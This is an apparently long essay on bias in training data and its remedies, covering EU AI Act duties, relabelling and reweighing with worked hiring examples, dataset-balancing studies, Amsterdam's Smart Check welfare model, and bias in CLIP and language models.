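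A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date has to comply with these duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool that came on the market in early 2027 without its provider ever having to examine the training data under Article 10.

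### Whether web-scale data can be tested

The audit works better on a file of job applicants than on the billions of web pages used to train a language model. A random sample can still measure common features of those pages, because its precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the collection. If 2.5% of pages are in African American English, a random sample of 10,000 will usually estimate that share to within 0.3 percentage points, provided someone can identify the dialect correctly. Rare combinations are harder to measure. If one page in a million describes a female mechanic, the same sample will probably contain none. Searching for the word "mechanic" finds more, but writers mention a mechanic's sex more often when she is a woman, so women will be overrepresented among the pages that state it.

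The first step of the audit is the larger problem, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose and the right mix of people in its answers depends on the request. Most pages also do not record who wrote them, so auditors have to infer the authors' groups. The usual idea of a label does not fit either, because a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, which assessors cannot correct as they would a rating. They can judge whether a page insults a group, but an insulting page may still accurately record what its author thought.

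Narrower tests are possible where a reference exists. Guilbeault's group could compare the ages of women in online pictures with census data. A developer can also compare a collection before and after filtering, as OpenAI did with its pictures. With the unfiltered collection as the reference, developers can find out whether a filter removed one group more often than another without deciding what a fair web would look like. They would need a different test to find out whether the unfiltered collection was fair.

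Outsiders can rarely do even this, because most developers keep their training data secret. But under the amended European Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A firm that turns a language model into a hiring tool could use this requirement to ask how the supplier filtered its text. The firm would still have to test the finished tool on applicants whose suitability it had established independently, because later stages of training can change a model's bias in ways its web data do not predict, as they did with OLMo 3's stories about women.

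## Whether correcting the training set works

An audit can show an employer that its records are biased, but the employer then has to choose a remedy. Many developers correct the data and leave the training procedure alone. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Distortions in the data cause much of the unfairness of models.
2. Developers can find these distortions before they deploy a model.
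3. They can remove the distortions by changing the data.
4. Changing the data is better than changing the model or its decisions.

The conclusion depends on all four assumptions. If the last one is false, for example, an employer that finds 80 wrong labels and could correct them might still do better to give group B a lower cut-off.

### Whether the data are to blame

The best evidence that data cause unfairness comes from experiments that changed only the data. Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group by changing only the label. Ceccon and colleagues more than doubled the gap between the sexes in an income model by falsifying a fifth of women's positive labels.

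Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, objects that the design of a model can also cause or worsen bias, and gives the length of training and differential privacy as examples. A model tends to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can leave more errors for a small group. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise, which makes it hard to tell from the model whether a particular person was in the data. Because each record has limited influence, the noise hides the pattern of a group of 40 people more easily than that of a group of 600.

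Balanced data can keep these choices from doing harm, but they do not guarantee equal errors. With 600 people in each group, the noise would affect both about equally, and Hall and colleagues' image models showed no amplification when their data contained no link between group and label. But Subramonian and colleagues derived gaps in error between groups of the same size, without any misleading correlation. And if a gap needs both a small group and a noisy training method, removing either would close it, so calling the data the cause does not settle which of the two a developer should change.

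The philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) separates where bias enters from who is responsible for it. It finds that bias can enter when people gather data, design an algorithm or build a model. *Biased Programmers?* (2020), which reports a field experiment, also treats biased data and biased programmers as likely contributors. The first premise is still true, because it claims only that data cause much of the unfairness, but it doesn't show that correcting the data will be enough.

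Hooker also doubts that developers can find the faults in time. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument, fixing the data requires developers to know in advance which sensitive attributes matter and to have complete, reliable records of them. In practice they rarely have either. Even an employer that knows everyone's group can't tell from its own files whether the manager's ratings are false. Developers can find faults best when they can check the dataset against something outside it, such as a census, the unfiltered version of a collection, or a sample that independent assessors have relabelled.

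### New data and new labels

If a training set leaves out a group or represents it poorly, the most direct remedy is to collect more data about that group. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compares three programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. One learned from UTKFace and another from FairFace, both widely used collections. The third learned from BalancedFace, which its makers assembled to fill gaps in the coverage of race and age. The table gives the share of each group that the programs classified correctly.

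| | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| White men | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Black women | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Black men | 92.5% | 75.8% | 73.5% |

The gap in accuracy between White and Black women fell from 28 points with UTKFace to 6 with BalancedFace, while overall accuracy fell slightly. But accuracy for Black men fell by 19 points, so the average of the rates for Black women and Black men hardly changed (from 73.8% to 72.8%). The program trained on UTKFace had classified too many Black people as men. Training on BalancedFace corrected that tendency but didn't make the program better at classifying Black faces overall.

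Collecting data can also introduce new faults or harm the people it is collected from. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* describes a phone app for finding potholes, which missed many in poorer neighbourhoods because fewer people there had smartphones. The paper supports collecting large, diverse datasets but says that how to do this in practice is an unsolved problem. According to Prospect's *How to make better algorithms*, Google allegedly sent contractors to offer dark-skinned homeless people $5 gift cards in return for being photographed.

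If the labels are wrong, the employer can correct them, but Favier and colleagues warn that changing the wrong people's labels can move a dataset even further from the fair distribution. Massaging, a method Kamiran and Calders developed in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011), shows how this can happen. It ranks people by their predicted chance of a positive label. It then changes the highest-ranked negative labels in the disadvantaged group to positive, and the same number of the lowest-ranked positive labels in the other group to negative, until both groups have the same rate of positive labels.

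In the applicant data with 80 wrong labels, massaging promotes 48 people in group B and demotes 48 in group A. The promoted people come from 110 high scorers with a negative label, 60 of whom are in fact suitable, so about 26 promotions are right and 22 are wrong. All 48 demotions are wrong, because the manager judged group A correctly. The number of wrong labels therefore rises from 80 to about 124.

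A model trained on the massaged file would still make better decisions than before, because 69% of group B's high scorers now have a positive label, up from 45%, so a cut-off of 50% accepts them. Massaging can thus improve a model while making the file a worse record of who is suitable. Having independent assessors relabel the file avoids this problem but costs far more.

### Reweighing the applicants

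Kamiran and Calders offer reweighing as a less intrusive alternative. It leaves every label alone and changes how much each example counts in training. The weight for a combination of group and label is

weight = P_D(A) × P_D(Y) / P_D(A, Y).

The developer can weight each training example according to its combination of group and label. The weight is the share of the data that combination would have if group and label were independent, divided by the share it actually has. For learners that can't use weights, the developer can instead duplicate some examples and leave out others.

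In the data where 100 suitable members of group B are missing, a third of the 900 applicants belong to group B, and four ninths of all applicants have a positive label. If group and label were independent, group B would have 900 × 1/3 × 4/9 ≈ 133 suitable applicants. It has 100, so each of them gets a weight of 1.33.

| Applicants | Number in the data | Weight | Weighted number | Number in the fair table |
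|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, suitable | 300 | 0.89 | 267 | 300 |
| Group A, not suitable | 300 | 1.11 | 333 | 300 |
| Group B, suitable | 100 | 1.33 | 133 | 200 |
| Group B, not suitable | 200 | 0.83 | 167 | 200 |

Both groups now have a rate of 44%, so the weighted data satisfy statistical parity. But the data do not match the fair distribution, in which the rate is 50% and group B makes up 40% of applicants instead of a third. Group A's rate was already correct, and the method lowered it to match group B's.

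Reweighing still helps somewhat here. Before reweighing, 75% of group A's high scorers and 60% of group B's had a positive label, so an employer filling a few places by rank would have chosen group A's high scorers first. In the weighted data, the share is 71% in both groups. People with the same score get the same prediction, although that prediction is slightly too low.

To recover the fair distribution exactly, the employer would give group B's suitable applicants a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1, so that each suitable member of group B also stands in for one who is missing. But the employer could choose those weights only if it knew that half of group B's suitable applicants were missing. Kamiran and Calders' method doesn't require this knowledge, because they assume that the overall rate of positive labels in the data should stay the same. They justify this assumption with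 cases such as a bank that can make only a limited number of loans. OpenAI could do better with the pictures for DALL·E 2 because it still had the unfiltered collection to compare them with.

The method does less for wrong labels. In the data with 80 mislabelled applicants, it makes the weighted share of positive labels 42% in both groups, but among high scorers the share is then 68% in group A and only 58% in group B. A cut-off of 50% accepts the high scorers in both groups, but a ranking still puts group A's first. If group B has shrunk to 20 suitable and 20 unsuitable people, group and label are already independent, so every weight is 1 and nothing changes. In the cases of bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe, a developer who assumed that prejudice had made the model too harsh would correct it in the wrong direction.

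### What happens when researchers balance the data

Real data contain many unrecorded features, which can make balancing a dataset ineffective. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained one model to recognise objects in photographs of people and another to recognise activities. They then removed photographs until men and women appeared about equally often with every object or activity.

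To measure bias, they trained a second program to guess the person's sex from the list of objects alone. It was right 68% of the time in the original collection of objects and 53% in the balanced one, compared with 50% by chance. They then had a program guess the person's sex from the model's predictions instead. They defined amplification as the difference between how often that guess is right and how often it would be right if the model made the same number of errors at random.

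The table gives amplification in percentage points and accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. In the adversarial versions, Wang and colleagues trained the model to hide the person's sex, as Xia and colleagues did with dialect.

| Training | Amplification, objects | Accuracy, objects | Amplification, activities | Accuracy, activities |
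|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 9.9 | 53.8 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Balanced data | 10.4 | 42.9 | 21.6 | 33.9 |
| Original data, adversarial | 4.6 | 52.5 | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Balanced data, adversarial | 2.5 | 39.0 | 4.6 | 30.4 |

Balancing did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabeled things in the pictures. For example, children might appear often in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men. A model can then use a child as a sign of cooking and predict cooking too often for women, even when the training pictures show equal numbers of men and women cooking.

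The result is less bleak than the paper's title suggests. Guesses of people's sex based on the object model's predictions were right 70% of the time with the original data and 63% with the balanced data, so the predictions did reveal less about sex. This was mainly because the labels revealed less, and the model added as much as before to what the labels revealed. Much of the model's drop in accuracy comes from having less data, since balancing cut the object collection from 22,826 photographs to 6,156.

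Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when balancing succeeds. They balanced the data using Kamiran and Calders' formula for the weights, mostly by leaving out examples. In one experiment, a model classified handwritten digits as low or high, and the colour of the noise at the top of each picture, red or blue, was strongly linked to the answer. When the model trained on these data was tested on pictures without this link, its accuracy was only 38% on the combination of digit and colour where it did worst. Training on balanced data raised this to 84%.

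Small changes to the set-up undid the success. When the pictures also contained a green cross whose position was related to both the digit and the colour, the figure was 56%, because the researchers had balanced the colour but not the cross's position. When the colour depended on the digit itself, the model got the worst-served combination wrong every time.

Balancing can also interfere with other remedies. Schrouff and colleagues took product reviews, whose text influences whether readers find them helpful, and added an artificial mark to common words. In the original data, the mark was unrelated to the quality of the text. Balancing links the two because it selects reviews partly by whether readers found them helpful, which depends on quality. If the developer then also requires the predictions to be independent of the mark, the model has to discard some information about quality. The same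 requirement worked better on the unbalanced data. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that developers should work out what causes what before deciding whether to balance.

In a set of celebrity photographs, about half of the women and 7% of the men had blond hair. Balancing the training set raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%.

Later studies also found limits to correcting the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares three ways to balance data: discarding examples from large groups, repeating examples from small ones, and changing how much each example counts. All three aim at the same distribution and gave almost the same average accuracy, but accuracy for the worst-served group differed greatly. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) tested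 FairBatch, a method that adjusts how often each group appears during training, on face pictures with heavily biased labels. FairBatch left the gap in equalized odds at 29 points and lowered accuracy by five points. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, no remedy removed all of the historical bias, and each improved some fairness measures but worsened others.

*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) traces this record to a lack of theory. Researchers can measure bias in a finished model, but they cannot calculate which changes to the data would produce the behaviour they want, so reweighting and resampling remain trial and error. That claim describes work on large neural networks well, but it is too sweeping for simple cases where the mathematics is known, such as the missing applicants. The third premise therefore holds when developers know what went wrong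 and have a reference to correct towards, but it is much weaker when they only make the groups' rates equal.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam tried to correct its training data under conditions few other organisations have matched. It had reason to be careful because of an earlier Dutch scandal, which Favier and colleagues recount. A system for selecting recipients of childcare benefits for audits led the tax administration to falsely accuse thousands of parents of fraud, and it disproportionately affected people without Dutch nationality.

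Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, predicted which welfare applications deserved an investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the code and had the city run tests on its data. The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, none of which was sex or ethnic background, and sent applications with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

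The training data came from past investigations, so the labels recorded caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients.

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these rates for the first model:

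| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be investigated needlessly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The last row shows the opposite disparity, with flags more often wrong for Dutch applicants. Both can be true because the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch applications were labelled as deserving investigation.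 Nobody could tell from the data whether that difference was real or came from the caseworkers, which is again the question of the fair distribution.

The city then reweighted the training data in the same direction as Kamiran and Calders' method. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. After reweighting, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongly flagged people in the test data. The City of Amsterdam stated in its official algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

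Even then, reweighting had side effects. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap, as well as the gap in how often a flag was wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which slightly overstates the case. The impossibility results prove that an imperfect model can't meet all the measures at once when base rates differ, but they don't prove that improving one measure always makes another worse.

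From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. In November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the project.

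Guo and Geiger (2025) reported in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* that the city had followed emerging best practice and spent a vast amount of time and money. MIT Technology Review published the article, and this account comes from the version that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished.

The excess of investigations probably arose because a model trained on data in which half the cases deserve investigation gives scores that are too high when few do. A higher threshold would have helped. The reversal is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know the cause. The link between group and label may have changed after training, a problem that *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes. If the weights lower one group's scores by enough to cancel a bias of 10 points in the old cases,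 but the bias among new applicants is only 4 points, the correction overshoots by 6 points.

Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran the tests, and the journalists could not see the individual records because of privacy law. The case shows that a correction can pass a test on recent, carefully reinvestigated cases and still not last, but it does not prove that reweighting fails in general.

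### Pretraining compared with later training

Developers train large models in stages, so they can correct the data at the start, at the end or throughout. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares these options in a controlled test. The researchers trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, each on a billion picture-caption pairs. For some versions, they switched between original and balanced data after 10% or 90% of the training.

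They distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one group, as when a model scores "man" higher than "woman" as a description of pictures that give no reason to prefer either. Association bias is a link between a group and a particular label, such as men and "pilot".

Representation bias depended mostly on the last data used in training, even when these made up only a tenth of the total. Developers can therefore correct it with a short final stage of balanced data. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether that time came early or late, so such a stage left most of the associations in place.

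Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried removing the links between sex and likely proxies, such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the general preference for one sex but worsened the associations between sex and occupation, probably because the data could not satisfy so many constraints at once. They conclude that balancing helps but is not sufficient. Balancing improved image classification but made the model worse at finding the right caption for a picture, although a better model design and stricter data filtering seemed to offset that loss.

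Evidence on language models fits this division fairly well, but none of the studies described here tested them in an equally controlled way. The small OLMo 2 model that Yahia and colleagues studied acquired most of its stereotypes early in pretraining. In Gadhia and colleagues' study of OLMo 3, later training brought many more women into the model's stories but left the stereotypes about occupations in place.

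In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English, and asked about the people who had written them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback had made the models more positive when a question explicitly mentioned Black people, but it had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

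Audits of language models in hiring have also found preferences that contradict the usual stereotypes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several leading models résumés and realistic details about the employer. Where the models showed a bias, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Old hiring records don't easily explain these preferences, and later training is a plausible source, but an audit of a finished model can't identify which stage caused them. The direction of the bias also depends on the task, since Guilbeault's group found that ChatGPT rated older men highest.

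Cleaning the pretraining data may therefore be the better way for developers to weaken specific stereotypes, while later training can quickly change how a model treats a group overall. Later training can also overcorrect, so an employer that buys a language model for hiring can't assume that any remaining bias is against the historically disadvantaged group.

### Correcting the data or the model

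One strong point in favour of the fourth premise is that a model trained on corrected data can make decisions without using anyone's group. With separate cut-offs, the employer has to ask each applicant's group and treat equal scores differently. Kamiran and Calders avoid using the group at that stage because it can amount to reverse discrimination, for which an organisation may be legally accountable. Corrected data also work with any type of model, and outsiders can inspect the data.

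However, changing the training procedure often gives better results than correcting the training set. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training on the original pictures of objects halved amplification and lowered accuracy by about one point, while balancing the training set lowered accuracy by eleven points and did not reduce amplification. *FairSplit* (2026) tests a method that separates information about the group from the rest of a model's internal representation. The researchers cut one group to 5% of the training pictures and did not rebalance them. The gap in equalized odds was 79 points for an ordinary model and 7 for FairSplit, while average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell from 84% to 81%. Adversarial training, which had worked for Wang and colleagues, left a gap of 73 points in this test, so correcting the model is not reliable either.

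Wang and colleagues found the lowest amplification when they used both remedies, and Roh and colleagues give a theoretical reason to combine them. The stronger the link between group and label in the training data, the more accuracy a model must lose to reach statistical parity. Roh and colleagues' method first resamples the data so that this link is as strong as it will be after deployment, rather than removing it, and then adds a fairness requirement to the training. This outperformed reweighing followed by the same kind of requirement. To estimate the link, the developer needs some labelled cases from after deployment, and if a prejudiced manager labels them, the estimate will reflect that prejudice.

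Collecting new data or relabelling old data can also take months, and the developer of a language model would then have to repeat an expensive pretraining run. Changing a cut-off takes minutes, and the employer can change it back. Karvonen and Marks removed most of the bias they found by adjusting a finished model's internal activity as it read each résumé, leaving a difference of less than 2.5% in every test.

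Privacy does not clearly favour either side. Reweighing requires knowing the group of every person in the training data, which may cover millions of people. Separate cut-offs require knowing the group of each new applicant, while testing a finished model requires this information only for a sample. European law allows developers to use the most sensitive data for these purposes only where strictly necessary, so a developer who could correct a model with a small sample would find it harder to justify collecting everyone's ethnic origin.

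Some critics reject the choice between fixing the data and fixing the model. Black et al. (2023) argue that fixes at a single point in a system's development often have little practical effect and can even increase the disparities they target, because decisions at every other point matter too. Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences* cites the concern that a focus on debiasing addresses only some kinds of bias and distracts from worse harms. In Amsterdam, for instance, equal error rates would still have left open whether the city should investigate welfare applicants based on a prediction at all.

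The fourth premise is false as a general rule. Correcting the data is better when the fault is known and local. For the hospital that used cost as its label, for example, changing each group's cut-off would not have put the sickest patients within each group first. When developers know only that the outcomes are unequal, adjusting the model is often cheaper and easier to undo. But with either approach, a biased test set can make the wrong remedy look best, as Legast and colleagues' experiments show. Amsterdam discovered its mistake because it kept checking people's cases after the correction had passed its test.
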